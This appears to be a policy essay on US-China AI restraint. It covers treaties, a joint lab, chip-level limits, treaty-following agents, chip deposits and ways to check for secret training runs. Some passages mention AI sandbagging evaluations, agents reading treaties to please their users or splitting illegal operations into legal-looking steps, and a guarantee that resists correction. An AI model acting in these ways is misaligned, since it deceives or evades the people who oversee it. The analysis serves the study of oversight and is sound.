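*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The gap between the two countries' published models is now about half that. Chinese officials can make the same calculation, so they would expect Washington to drop a unilateral pledge as soon as China caught up. Such a pledge is mainly useful as a first step that gives China a chance to respond in kind.

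A conditional pledge gives the leader a better reason to keep its word, because breaking it restarts the race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) models whether that reason is strong enough. It concludes that two blocs would probably keep an agreement if winning the race were worth about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, the first bloc to break the agreement had at most a 75 per cent chance of winning, and a race carried at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe.

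A simplified version shows why. Suppose a country values the existing balance at 1, victory at 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe at 0. With a 75 per cent chance of winning, breaking the agreement is worth 1.125 on average if there is no catastrophe. The country therefore keeps the agreement only if the risk of catastrophe is above about 11 per cent. If a longer head start raised its chance of winning to 90 per cent, the risk would have to be above about 26 per cent. With a 60 per cent chance of winning, it would keep the agreement even if racing carried no risk of catastrophe.

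So a conditional pledge is more stable if each side can resume quickly when the other cheats. A country that dismissed its researchers and sold its chips would show great sincerity, but it would also give a cheating rival a longer head start.

A government's pledge doesn't bind private companies unless a law backs it. Amodei's proposed speed limits would be laws of this kind, and even a treaty would need one. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, Congress passed an act in 1998 to apply it to American companies. Repealing a law is public, so it gives a rival some warning. But the law would have to cover the Pentagon as well as the companies, and China couldn't go to court if an American agency quietly stopped enforcing it. Congress could also make the limit lapse if China built a forbidden system.

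### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a full treaty of fifteen articles. They mainly fear that superintelligence would kill everyone, but a working ban on it would also stop any state from using it to dominate the others. The United States and China would form an executive council, which other countries could join later, and each member would have a veto.

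The treaty limits the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, used to train a model.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it in writing, and it may use only methods on an agreed list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
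| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Ban |

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues set the limits low to leave a margin for better training methods. On the estimate they use, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After two years, a run at the ceiling would therefore produce a model as capable as one that had needed nine times as much computing at the start. If this continued, the ceiling would eventually have to fall low enough to restrict ordinary home computers.

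To prevent this, the treaty also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this monitoring more practical than it sounds. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make the limits last.

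The treaty allows research on particular applications if it doesn't advance general abilities. The whale-call model discussed earlier could therefore be legal. The treaty would block runaway research as a route to decisive strategic advantage but leave some narrower military routes open.

Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building within 120 days. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could check.

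The treaty's penalties begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment of any country working towards superintelligence, and the other members would agree not to treat a measured attack as aggression. This would write a version of mutual assured AI malfunction into law. The United States would accept in advance that China might, under certain conditions, lawfully destroy an American data centre.

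Short of that, enforcement against the two main members looks weak. Inspecting an undeclared site requires the council's consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its spies and decide whether to attack.

A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would still face attack if it then pursued superintelligence. These terms are a strong deterrent on paper, but a United States determined to build superintelligence would be unlikely to hand over its chips first. China would then have to rely on how long the United States needed to build it. That might not be long, because the treaty leaves existing chips in use. Scher and colleagues say that scrapping the chips and the industry that makes them might extend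 that time to a decade or more, but they think monitored chips are too useful to give up.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also lets countries keep running old models. In August 2025, it wasn't obvious to the team that those models could do much to help create superintelligence. Amodei reported a year later that AI had drastically sped up AI research, which undercuts this assumption. A treaty signed now would have to control what existing models do, and Scher and colleagues say that would require more invasive checks.

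They acknowledge that the treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, creating powers that governments could abuse, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors, and hurting industry and financial markets. They also say it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", which is only partly true. The United States could no longer extend its lead, but it would keep the best existing models and most of the chips, and China could no longer train a model to match them. China might well see this as the permanent second place that Salib and Goldstein think it would refuse.

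A deal between the two countries alone would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up, so Scher and colleagues want nearly every state to join. In their 2026 version, they noted that tens of thousands of people had signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, but said the political will for a treaty still did not exist.

### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, think a ban on advanced AI would sacrifice too much. A country that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools, but one that gives up advanced AI also gives up new medicines and economic growth. They would rather have both countries get powerful AI at the same time. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, so the leading country can let its rival catch up by sharing its own.

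The leader could share an inferior model and keep a better one secret. To address this, Goldstein and Salib propose merging a top American laboratory with a top Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and making the merged laboratory the best in the world. Both governments would put their AI investment into it, and it would hire the best researchers from each country. It would build one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. As long as the laboratory stayed at the frontier, each country would know that it was at the frontier too.

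A joint laboratory doesn't solve the problem. Chinese officials would have to ask whether it was better than every secret American laboratory, instead of whether the shared model was the best America had built. Improving the joint laboratory doesn't help much, because its American staff could take what they learned to a secret project at home. If that project started from the shared model and added a month of its own work, it would be ahead, however good the shared model was.

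The proposal does make cheating harder. If nearly all the best researchers and chips were in the joint laboratory, a secret project would have little to work with, and people might notice which researchers were missing. But this protection depends much more on how few resources remain outside the laboratory than on the laboratory's rank in the world. Aarne and Petrie accordingly suggest that a shared project would need checks for frontier development elsewhere. Goldstein and Salib don't describe any, and with good enough checks the two countries could sign a treaty instead of sharing a laboratory.

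They also want the countries to split the computing power for running AI roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a country that can't run it. If the split covered all AI computing power, and the United States had nine times as much as China, it would have to hand over four-ninths of its capacity. Without a transfer, the United States could run nine times as many copies of the same model as China.

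Either country could copy the model before leaving, so it would lose future progress but keep the progress already made. If most of the laboratory's computers were in the United States, China would lose far more from a split.

The laboratory also wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence. It could spend more on safety than two racing laboratories would, but its pooled talent and money might produce the dangerous systems sooner, and the two superpowers could become able to dominate everyone else.

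### Removing dangerous abilities

A leader could instead build powerful AI without the abilities that would let it overpower other countries. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee, because it would remove the option of breaking the promise. The leader might guarantee, for example, that its AI couldn't design a new class of weapon or carry out devastating cyberattacks.

Patell and Guest point out that such abilities may appear as a by-product of general skill. A model that understands software well enough to find and repair flaws doesn't need to be taught to attack computer networks. The developer would therefore have to remove the ability deliberately, and keep removing it as the model improved in other ways. It would have to remove enough to eliminate the danger without ruining the model for defensive work. The leader would still have the model, and might be able to train the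 skill back in.

Even if the removal worked, the model could help build a successor that had the forbidden abilities. Patell and Guest call this the succession problem. A possible solution is to make each system refuse to help build a successor unless that successor will have the same guarantee, including the refusal. In principle, the guarantee could then continue from one system to the next indefinitely.

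But a single failure would end the guarantee. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of passing it on intact, it would have only about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten generations. AI companies now release several models a year, so ten generations might not take long. The leader's engineers could also build the successor themselves, or use an older model that never had the guarantee.

Patell and Guest add that success would also be dangerous, because people need to be able to change an AI's goals if they turn out to be wrong, and this guarantee would work by resisting such changes. The same technique could lock in a tyrant's principles as easily as respect for other countries. The leading power would have to weigh its rival's fear of domination against everyone's fear of an AI that nobody could correct.

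### Chips that enforce the limit

All these commitments would be easier to trust if the chips themselves enforced the limit. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can read everything going in or out. They call the device a flexHEG.

During training, these processors would add up the operations across all the chips. They could then sign a statement that the total was below an agreed limit, without revealing the model or the exact total. They could also stop the run at the limit unless its owner had a licence. If someone tampered with the case, the device would erase its secret keys so that it could no longer sign anything, and it might also blow fuses to disable the chip.

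The device's software would expire every few months. Under Aarne and Petrie's basic plan, a group of major states would all have to sign any change to the rules, but a majority could extend the existing rules. No single state could rewrite the limit or shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign an extension.

A flexHEG can count operations, but it can't determine their purpose. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for software flaws, where the chip can't detect whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. A limit based on a model's abilities would require tests that work even if the developer has trained the model to underperform, and nobody knows how to make such tests. A country that can make its own chips could also go back to making them without flexHEGs, though this would take time and its rivals might notice.

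Aarne and Petrie describe several ways to use the chips to preserve a balance of power. The simplest is to cap the size of each model, but the country with more chips could still improve its training methods faster and so build more capable models within the same cap. A limit on each country's total computing power would address this problem better, and would need only good tracking of ordinary chips.

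The chips could also make sharing safer. An American model could run on sealed chips in China. Chinese users couldn't copy the model or remove its safeguards, and the United States couldn't see how they used it or take it back. This would guarantee China a share of American progress, but China would still need to know that the model was America's best.

A more drastic option is a mutual veto, in which chips need regular licences from both sides. Aarne and Petrie expect the weaker country to use the threat of withholding licences mainly to make the leader slow down or share. Because the rival could shut down much of the leader's economy, the leader would probably agree only if it thought the alternative was war.

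The leading power would much prefer to promise only that it won't develop technology that undermines other countries' nuclear deterrents. Aarne and Petrie warn that a rival who accepted this might be hopelessly behind by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared. The rival would do better to press for a balance of power early, while it still had something to bargain with.

The strictest version isn't always the most stable. If the chips enforce the rules, neither country can suddenly abandon them. But if the United States secretly freed its own chips and then refused to sign any change to the rules, China's chips would still be limited. If the chips only reported what they were doing, China could resume as soon as it caught the United States cheating, which would shorten the head start. Aarne and Petrie therefore lean towards reporting alone. They would favour enforcement if a few hours of cheating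 could bring a decisive advantage, which they thought implausible in 2025.

None of these controls is ready. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs "conceptual" and recommends working on simpler controls in parallel, such as chips that need a licence to keep running. Some of the parts exist, since chipmakers already sell processors that encrypt data and can prove certain facts about their own state. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that controls able to withstand a capable state were two to five years away, so late 2027 at the earliest, but that less secure versions might take only months. In February 2026 Patell and Guest still cited an estimate of "several years" for flexHEGs.

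New chips would then have to replace the old ones, or engineers would have to retrofit them, which Scher and colleagues think could take one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also consider changing the software on existing chips. Until such controls are secure, the draft treaty would rely on inspectors with continuous physical access to the data centres, and on switching off whatever they couldn't check.

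## Limiting what an advantage may be used for

If the leader builds such systems anyway, it can try to limit how it uses them. Patell and Guest set out measures that the United States could begin now: diplomacy, changes to AI models, careful appointments, rules for government use, and closer oversight of secret weapons, war and covert action. They doubt that any one of these would reassure a rival, but think that several together might. They also describe three devices that would bind the leader more tightly, none of which exists yet.

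### Diplomacy and appointments

Private assurances are weak evidence of restraint, since an aggressive government can give them as easily as a restrained one. Patell and Guest still see several uses for regular talks. Over the years, Chinese officials would learn something about what their American counterparts want. The talks could draw attention to benefits that China would share, such as the eradication of diseases, and provide channels for negotiating stronger commitments. They would also help American officials find out whether China believed the promise or was considering an attack. Each new administration could renew the promise, which would help a little with the type shift problem.

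Mazarr recommends that the United States use new AI capabilities with restraint. Doing so would be better evidence than a speech, because the United States would be giving up something it could do. But the power shift problem would still limit its value as evidence.

A president could also appoint military and political leaders whose careers show respect for other countries' sovereignty, especially to the few posts that oversee secret weapons programmes. But Chinese officials may know little about these people, and the next president can replace them.

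### Sovereignty in model specifications

A model specification sets out how a developer wants its AI to behave. Anthropic calls its version a constitution. Developers train their models to follow these documents, which makes the intended behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Patell and Guest suggest adding to them respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 statement with China. Ideally, a model trained this way would refuse to help destroy another state, whoever asked.

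The wording would matter a great deal. In the same communiqué, the United States acknowledged the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, so a model required only to respect sovereignty would need to decide whether it could help Taiwan arm itself. A ban on helping to destroy or subjugate another state would be narrower and probably easier to train. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that it may be harder to train a model to obey international agreements than a rule against making biological weapons, because that rule never has to change and agreements do.

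Government rules could make the promise somewhat harder to break. Patell and Guest propose that agencies state which guarantees their models carry, audit any removal of a guarantee, let as few people as possible use the altered models, and change the specification only through a public process. Breaking the promise would then take more steps, and more people would know about it.

The Pentagon might resist even this. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, Anthropic let the military use its Claude models, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human involvement. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit every lawful use and labeled the company a security risk. A federal judge sided with Anthropic, but Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in September an appeals court upheld the decision to bar it from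 military contracts. A company that added a sovereignty clause on its own could lose its contracts in the same way, and the Pentagon could buy from a competitor.

The rule would therefore have to come from the government and cover every supplier. Congress could put it in the annual defence authorisation act. The Center for American Progress has already called for limits in the 2027 act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, though to protect safety, ethics and legal obligations rather than to reassure China.

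### Treaty-following AI

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes building AI agents that obey their government except when an order would break a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for any clause the order might violate and consider what the clause could mean. If the text was unclear, it could consult other international law or the rulings of a tribunal set up for the treaty. It would then estimate the chance that the action would breach the treaty, and refuse if that chance was higher than the treaty allowed. For example, if the treaty protected a rival's early-warning radar, the agent would refuse to disable it, even if the order came from the president.

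Such agents could replace a check that governments may soon lose. Today a government needs many people to help it break a treaty, and some of them may object, talk to the press or fear prosecution. AI agents loyal to the government but indifferent to the law would do none of these things. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

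Legal skill may not be the main obstacle. In 2025, experimenters anonymously entered AI-written arguments in a leading international law competition for students, and the judges gave them average to superior scores. But an agent's written reasoning may not show how it reached its decision, and an agent trained to please its users may choose readings of the treaty that suit those users. A team of agents could also divide an illegal operation into steps that each look legal. Governments would probably want their agents to take their side on unclear clauses, as their lawyers do.

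*Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that a model's reasoning is probabilistic and so can't guarantee that a restriction will hold. It recommends firm controls on which outside systems an agent can reach. These controls would guard against accidents more dependably, but they would do little to reassure a rival, because the leader's own administrators would set them and could change them.

The leader could change the model too. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model on examples of it agreeing to requests it used to refuse, and Patell and Guest cite research showing that this is cheap. The American government or its suppliers could show inspectors the treaty-following version and run an altered one in a military data centre. They could also build the next model without training it to follow the treaty. Treaty-following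 AI would therefore protect China better from a rogue official or a hasty order than from a government that had decided to break the treaty.

### Secret weapons, war and covert action

The Pentagon protects its most sensitive weapons in special access programmes. If it gives a programme "waived" status, it can leave information out of its reports to Congress and brief only four people on each of the congressional defence and intelligence committees. Patell and Guest would forbid this status for weapons developed with AI. They would also have the Pentagon declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression. They would include the under secretary for policy, who helps oversee these programmes, in talks with rivals. Patell and Guest warn that these steps could lead a rival to think such weapons were coming. Chinese officials would also be relying on members of Congress who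 couldn't tell them what they had learned.

The laws on war and covert action have several gaps that matter here.

| Existing or proposed rule | How an AI-led attack could escape it |
|---|---|
| The president must report the use of force within 48 hours and end unauthorised hostilities within 60 days | A disarming strike could be over before the report was due. In 2011 the government also argued that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities" |
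| Congress must approve a war | In 2018 the Justice Department held that strikes on Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense |
| A 2014 bill would have required consultation on combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week | The attack might involve no soldiers and take less than a week |
| The president must tell the intelligence committees about a covert action before it starts | In "extraordinary circumstances" the president can tell only eight congressional leaders, and can renew this limit after 180 days |
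| A president who gives no advance notice must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" | The law sets no deadline |

Patell and Guest want a law requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state. For covert action, they suggest a fixed deadline, an end to the 180-day exception, and notice to more committees when an operation might amount to a use of force. They also suggest defining an attack by its effect on the other country, rather than by whether soldiers take part or how long it lasts.

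The war with Iran shows how little Congress can do once fighting has started. By September 2026 both chambers had passed a resolution directing President Trump to end it (DeCamp, 2026, *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution*), but the war continued. Such resolutions don't need the president's signature, and a 1983 Supreme Court ruling left it doubtful whether presidents have to obey them. The Senate rejected another attempt 49-50 in September and one more in November (Project Euthyna, 2026, *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51*).

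A law that required a vote before an attack would reassure a rival more. But Congress passed none of the three reform bills that Patell and Guest list (from 2014, 2021 and 2023). Such a bill would also need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

### Chips held abroad

The United States could place a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it then overpowered another state, the host country would seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest prefer chips to a deposit of money because the United States could leave chips abroad indefinitely and still use them. A deposit would need a repayment date, and the United States could collect the money and attack the next day.

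Like any forfeit, the deposit must be worth at least as much to the leader as domination. Suppose the leader produces $30 trillion a year and deposits chips worth $1 trillion, or about 12 days of output. If an aggressive president would give up ten days of output to dominate China, the deposit is large enough, as long as the host is certain to destroy the chips. If American forces have an even chance of recovering the chips first, the expected loss is only about six days of output and the deposit is too small.

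The table shows what happens as AI makes the economy larger.

| Size of the economy | $1 trillion in days of output | Deposit needed if forfeiture is certain | Deposit needed if forfeiture has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 12.2 | $0.8 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| 2 times larger | 6.1 | $1.6 trillion | $3.3 trillion |
| 5 times larger | 2.4 | $4.1 trillion | $8.2 trillion |
| 20 times larger | 0.6 | $16.4 trillion | $32.9 trillion |

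The table assumes domination is always worth ten days of output, because a given sum matters less to a richer country. If the value of domination stayed fixed in dollars, the deposit wouldn't have to grow. But chips also get cheaper. If the economy became 20 times larger and the same chips cost a tenth as much, the leader could replace them with about an hour and a half of output.

Patell and Guest suggest adding to the deposit as the economy grows. They also consider depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts, but a government willing to subjugate China would probably also be willing to risk losing artefacts like the Declaration of Independence.

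The replacement price may understate the loss, since new chips take time to make and the leader might need the old ones to stay ahead. If the United States has nine times China's computing capacity, it would have to keep eight-ninths of that capacity abroad for its forfeiture to bring the country down to China's level, which no American government is likely to accept. Even if it placed half its capacity abroad, that share would fall to a sixteenth after total capacity doubled three times, unless it also sent new chips.

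The leader could cheat by building spare capacity at home, or by retaking the chips by force. Patell and Guest note that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so the leader would have to strike the host and the rival at once. Striking both is harder, but a leader able to disarm China could probably overpower a small host too. The rival could fake evidence of a breach, put pressure on the host, or try to steal the models running on the chips. Nobody has yet built chips that a foreign government can reliably destroy but can't spy on or use for itself. There is also no trusted way to decide within minutes whether the leader has broken its promise.

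### Weapons that fire only in reply

In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler wrote about "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. In the strictest version that Patell and Guest describe, a computer would control the weapon and unlock it only if sensor data about a possible attack matched an agreed definition of aggression. Such a shield would have to restrain the state itself, unlike the locks that armed forces already put on nuclear weapons, which prevent unauthorised use by individuals but leave the codes with the state.

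The leader could cheat by feeding the sensors false signs of an attack, or by keeping other weapons without locks. The rival could hide a real attack from the sensors so that the leader's weapons stayed locked. Each side would have reason to propose a definition of aggression that it secretly knew how to exploit. Nobody has built a system that can reliably recognise an attack while two governments try to deceive it, or shown how a rival could inspect the locks without learning the weapons' secrets.

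A simpler lock would depend only on location. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III nuclear missile that disables itself when it enters an adversary's airspace. Such a missile would be useless for retaliation, so the United States would have to keep others without the lock. This kind of lock makes more sense for drones.

Even a perfect lock might not prevent a first strike. Suppose the leader's interceptors can fire only at incoming missiles, but its other weapons have no locks. The leader uses those weapons to destroy most of the rival's missiles, and the rival launches the rest in reply. The interceptors detect a real attack, unlock as designed and shoot the missiles down. Patell and Guest say that active shields must make up a large part of the arsenal. Against a nuclear power, the weapons without locks would also have to be too few to disarm it, or the lock would have to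 depend on who attacked first.

### Automatic penalties

Similar sensors could trigger a penalty for a first strike instead of preventing it. If they detected a first strike by the United States, they would lock or destroy important American assets, such as AI systems, weapons or parts of the financial system. In the simplest example from Patell and Guest, a switch would cut the power to military data centres. The agreement would set how long the loss lasted. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a somewhat similar mechanism for restoring sanctions.

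The leader could cheat by blocking the signal, installing a backup power supply or building more data centres without the switch. Patell and Guest suggest that trying to build such data centres could itself trigger the penalty, but the rival would first have to detect the attempt. The leader might also accept the penalty. If a strike takes an hour and the power fails in the second hour, the rival has already lost its weapons and can't stop the leader from repairing the switch. The penalty would have to interrupt the strike itself, or do damage that even a dominant country couldn't quickly repair.

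A rival could abuse the device by faking an American strike and attacking while the data centres were down. How easy this would be depends on the sensors. Patell and Guest point out that jamming an authenticated message may be easier than forging one, but that with radar or seismic sensors, creating a false signal may be easier than hiding every real one. A way to cancel the penalty would make false alarms less dangerous, but an aggressive leader could use it too. No existing trigger is reliable enough for either side to trust.

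American agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had gained lasting access to critical infrastructure in the United States. If the hackers still have that access, China may already be able to impose a cruder penalty without any agreement.

### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | Does it bind after the power shift? | Does it survive a change of leaders? | Can the rival check it? | Is it politically possible? |
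|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | No | Only if new leaders renew it | It can hear the words but not test the intentions | Yes |
| Sovereignty in model specifications | Only until someone retrains the models | Weakly | It can read the text but not tell which model is running | Yes for companies, doubtful for the Pentagon |
| Restrained appointees | Only if power doesn't change them | No | Partly, from their records | Yes, if the president wants it |
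| Rules for government use | Weakly | Better as a law than as an order | It can see only the published rules | Possible, but the Pentagon may resist |
| Oversight of secret programmes | Only if officials obey Congress | Yes, if it is law | Hardly at all | Difficult |
| War powers and covert action | Only if the president obeys the law | Yes, until repeal | It can read the law but not see covert plans | Difficult |
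| Treaty-following AI | Only until someone retrains or replaces it | Yes, with the same weakness | Not yet | Unlikely soon |
| Chip deposit | Only if it grows and the host can hold it | Yes, while the chips stay abroad | Largely, by counting chips | Very unlikely |
| Defence-only weapons | Yes, if the leader has few others | Yes, if nobody can remove the locks | Not yet | Very unlikely |
| Automatic penalties | Yes, if the leader can't disable or quickly repair them | Yes, with the same condition | Not yet | Very unlikely |

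A later president could undo most of the measures that a president could adopt tomorrow. The devices that might make a dominant country keep its promises would require it to give up some control over its own defences. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to this today, and that it is far from obvious that the country should.

A combination of measures helps most if they can't all fail for the same reason. Suppose there are four, each with a 30 per cent chance of stopping a president who wants to break the promise. If they work independently, at least one succeeds about 76 per cent of the time. A rival that had put its chance of being subjugated at 32 per cent would then lower it to about 8 per cent. But if one president can replace the officials, rewrite the rules and order the models retrained, the four measures may work little better than one. If they work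 no better than one, the rival's estimate would fall only to about 22 per cent, still above the 20 per cent limit in the earlier example. The best measures to add are therefore those outside the president's control, such as laws that only Congress can repeal and chips that another country holds.

### Whether promises invite further demands

Patell and Guest argue that restraint is meant to benefit the United States, because a preventive war with a country of similar strength would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. This is their reply to Americans who would object that reassuring China is a concession the United States doesn't owe it. Restraint would only require the United States to care more about avoiding that war than about keeping the ability to destroy its rivals. At times during the Cold War, it designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear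 war.

A country that can bind itself may also become easier to coerce, and this worry is harder to answer. China gains little by demanding a promise that the United States cannot make believable. But once American chips sat in another country, China could insist that the United States also forfeit them for selling arms to Taiwan or restricting exports. Patell and Guest accept that rivals might use these methods to force unreasonable commitments. They leave the problem to future research, which they suggest could look for mechanisms that suit reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty, and work out which other demands would be reasonable.

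On this test, a drone that shuts down at China's border is a good choice, because China can't use the shutdown to enforce a trade deal. Whoever holds chip deposits or power switches can use them to punish anything the agreement counts as a breach. A leader that accepted either would want a short, fixed list of breaches that nobody could extend without its consent.

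## Checking that the promise is kept

A promise of restraint will calm a rival only if the rival can tell when the leader breaks it. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* quotes Amodei as saying at the World Economic Forum that American companies couldn't slow down because an agreement binding both countries would be very hard to enforce.

### Known and unknown systems

The rival has to check that the leader's known systems stay within the limit and that the leader has no unknown ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives two ways the leader could break each condition. It could break the first by lying about what it trained, or by truthfully declaring a forbidden model and hoping that inspectors miss the violation. It could break the second by working secretly in a known data centre or by building a hidden one.

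A rational leader that decided to cheat would choose whichever of the four methods inspectors were least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, the leader would build a hidden data centre, and the scheme would have only about a 20 per cent chance of catching it.

Unknown systems are harder to check because the rival has to establish that none exist. Inspectors can ask for a model they know about and test it, but they would have to find a hidden one first, and it could be in any building they haven't searched. Testing the leader's public products doesn't help, since the leader would probably keep a forbidden system private.

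Baker and colleagues suggest tracking AI chips, as Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would. The other inputs to AI are harder to track, because electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and data take up too little space to find.

### Six methods

Baker and colleagues describe six methods of checking, each of which could in principle address all four kinds of cheating. They based their analysis on published research and 18 expert interviews, so most of what they describe is a design that nobody has tested against a determined state.

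| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which models, data and code the chips used | Chips with a hidden back door, or without the features | Basic versions exist but are probably hackable |
| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Secret work disguised as declared work | Needs years of development or existing devices that prove suitable |
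| Power meters and other sensors | Computing that the declared work doesn't explain | Anything within the margin of error | Needs research and new equipment |
| Whistleblowers | Any cheating that staff know about | A project with a small, loyal team | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between their accounts | Good liars | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and messages | Whatever the leader protects well | A rival can begin alone |

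Security features inside the chips could provide the most detailed information. Suppose China wants to know whether an American model can help track submarines. China encrypts its test questions and the United States encrypts the model. A chip then decrypts both, but only for a program that both countries have read in advance. The program runs the test and releases only a pass or a fail, with a digital signature to show that nobody altered the result. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced versions of this technology, known as Confidential Computing, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic. But China would have to trust that the chip's maker hadn't left a backdoor.

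The sensors help inspectors check for undeclared computing, much as an odometer can be used to check a taxi driver's record of the day's trips. The leader declares its training runs, and inspectors repeat random parts of them on a small, secure set of computers to check that they are genuine. They then estimate the site's total computing from its power consumption. If the declared runs account for only 80 per cent of the total, the rest went to undeclared work. The leader could try to hide this work by pretending that its chips are less efficient than they are, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to detect this.

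Whistleblower programmes and interviews are the easiest methods to set up, but they depend on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. A government that can frighten its staff into silence defeats both. These methods may also become less effective as AI improves, because if AI agents do most of the work on a secret project, fewer people will know enough to report it.

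Satellite images can supplement these checks. Cottier and Bye's 2026 study of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia in effect tested this method. Even though they already knew where the campus was, their highest estimate of its capacity was about four times their lowest.

All six methods are designed for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a narrow military application may need far less computing power. A rival could therefore check a limit on superintelligence much more easily than a ban on software that finds submarines.

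### A secret training run

The number of chips that a secret project needs is

*N* = *C*/(*ruT*)

where *C* is the number of operations in the training run, *r* is the number each chip can do per second, *u* is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and *T* is the length of the run in seconds.

Suppose a frontier training run takes 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. This figure is a rough assumption, since companies rarely publish it. Nvidia's B200 chip can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. If each chip reaches 40 per cent of that speed, finishing the run in a year would take about 35,000 chips. A server with eight of these chips draws up to 14.3 kilowatts. With another fifth for cooling and other equipment, the project would draw about 75 megawatts, about as much as 60,000 American homes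 use.

The same run would take about 80,000 of the older H100s. That is roughly the estimated capacity of Huawei's entire campus, but only about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's.

A hidden site of this size would leave several signs:

- a new substation or power line
- rows of cooling equipment, and the heat they give off
- chip purchases worth billions of dollars
- well-known researchers who stop publishing or change jobs without explanation

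The chips are probably the best of these clues, because so few factories make them. Power use is a weaker clue, since an aluminium smelter can use several times as much. The leader could also spread the work over ten sites of 3,500 chips each. Training would be slower, but each site would draw only 7.5 megawatts and look like an ordinary small data centre.

The United States might not need a hidden site to break its promise. It could use 7 per cent of Colossus 2 for a year, and nobody would see a new building or an unusual delivery of chips. Inspectors would notice only if they measured the site's computing to within a few per cent. For an American promise, secret work in known data centres may therefore be a harder problem than hidden sites.

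The size of the American lead in chips also makes counting them less reassuring to China. Suppose the United States has the equivalent of 9 million H100s and China has 1 million, the ratio Parrack estimates. If inspectors can account for 99 per cent of the chips in each country, the United States could still be hiding 90,000 and China 10,000. The hidden American chips would be enough for the secret run, which would take eight years on the hidden Chinese chips. China would need inspections in the United States to be about nine times as accurate to be as reassured as the United States.

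These figures cover only the final run. A real project would also need chips for experiments, although it could skip some experiments by using methods already tested in permitted research. It could reduce the number of chips it needs even more by starting from an existing model.

### How better algorithms shrink the project

Scher and colleagues assume that computing needs fall threefold each year. The table applies that rate to the secret project, which uses the same chips and still takes a year.

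| Years from now | B200 chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,000 | 75 MW |
| 1 | 12,000 | 25 MW |
| 2 | 3,900 | 8 MW |
| 3 | 1,300 | 3 MW |
| 4 | 440 | 1 MW |

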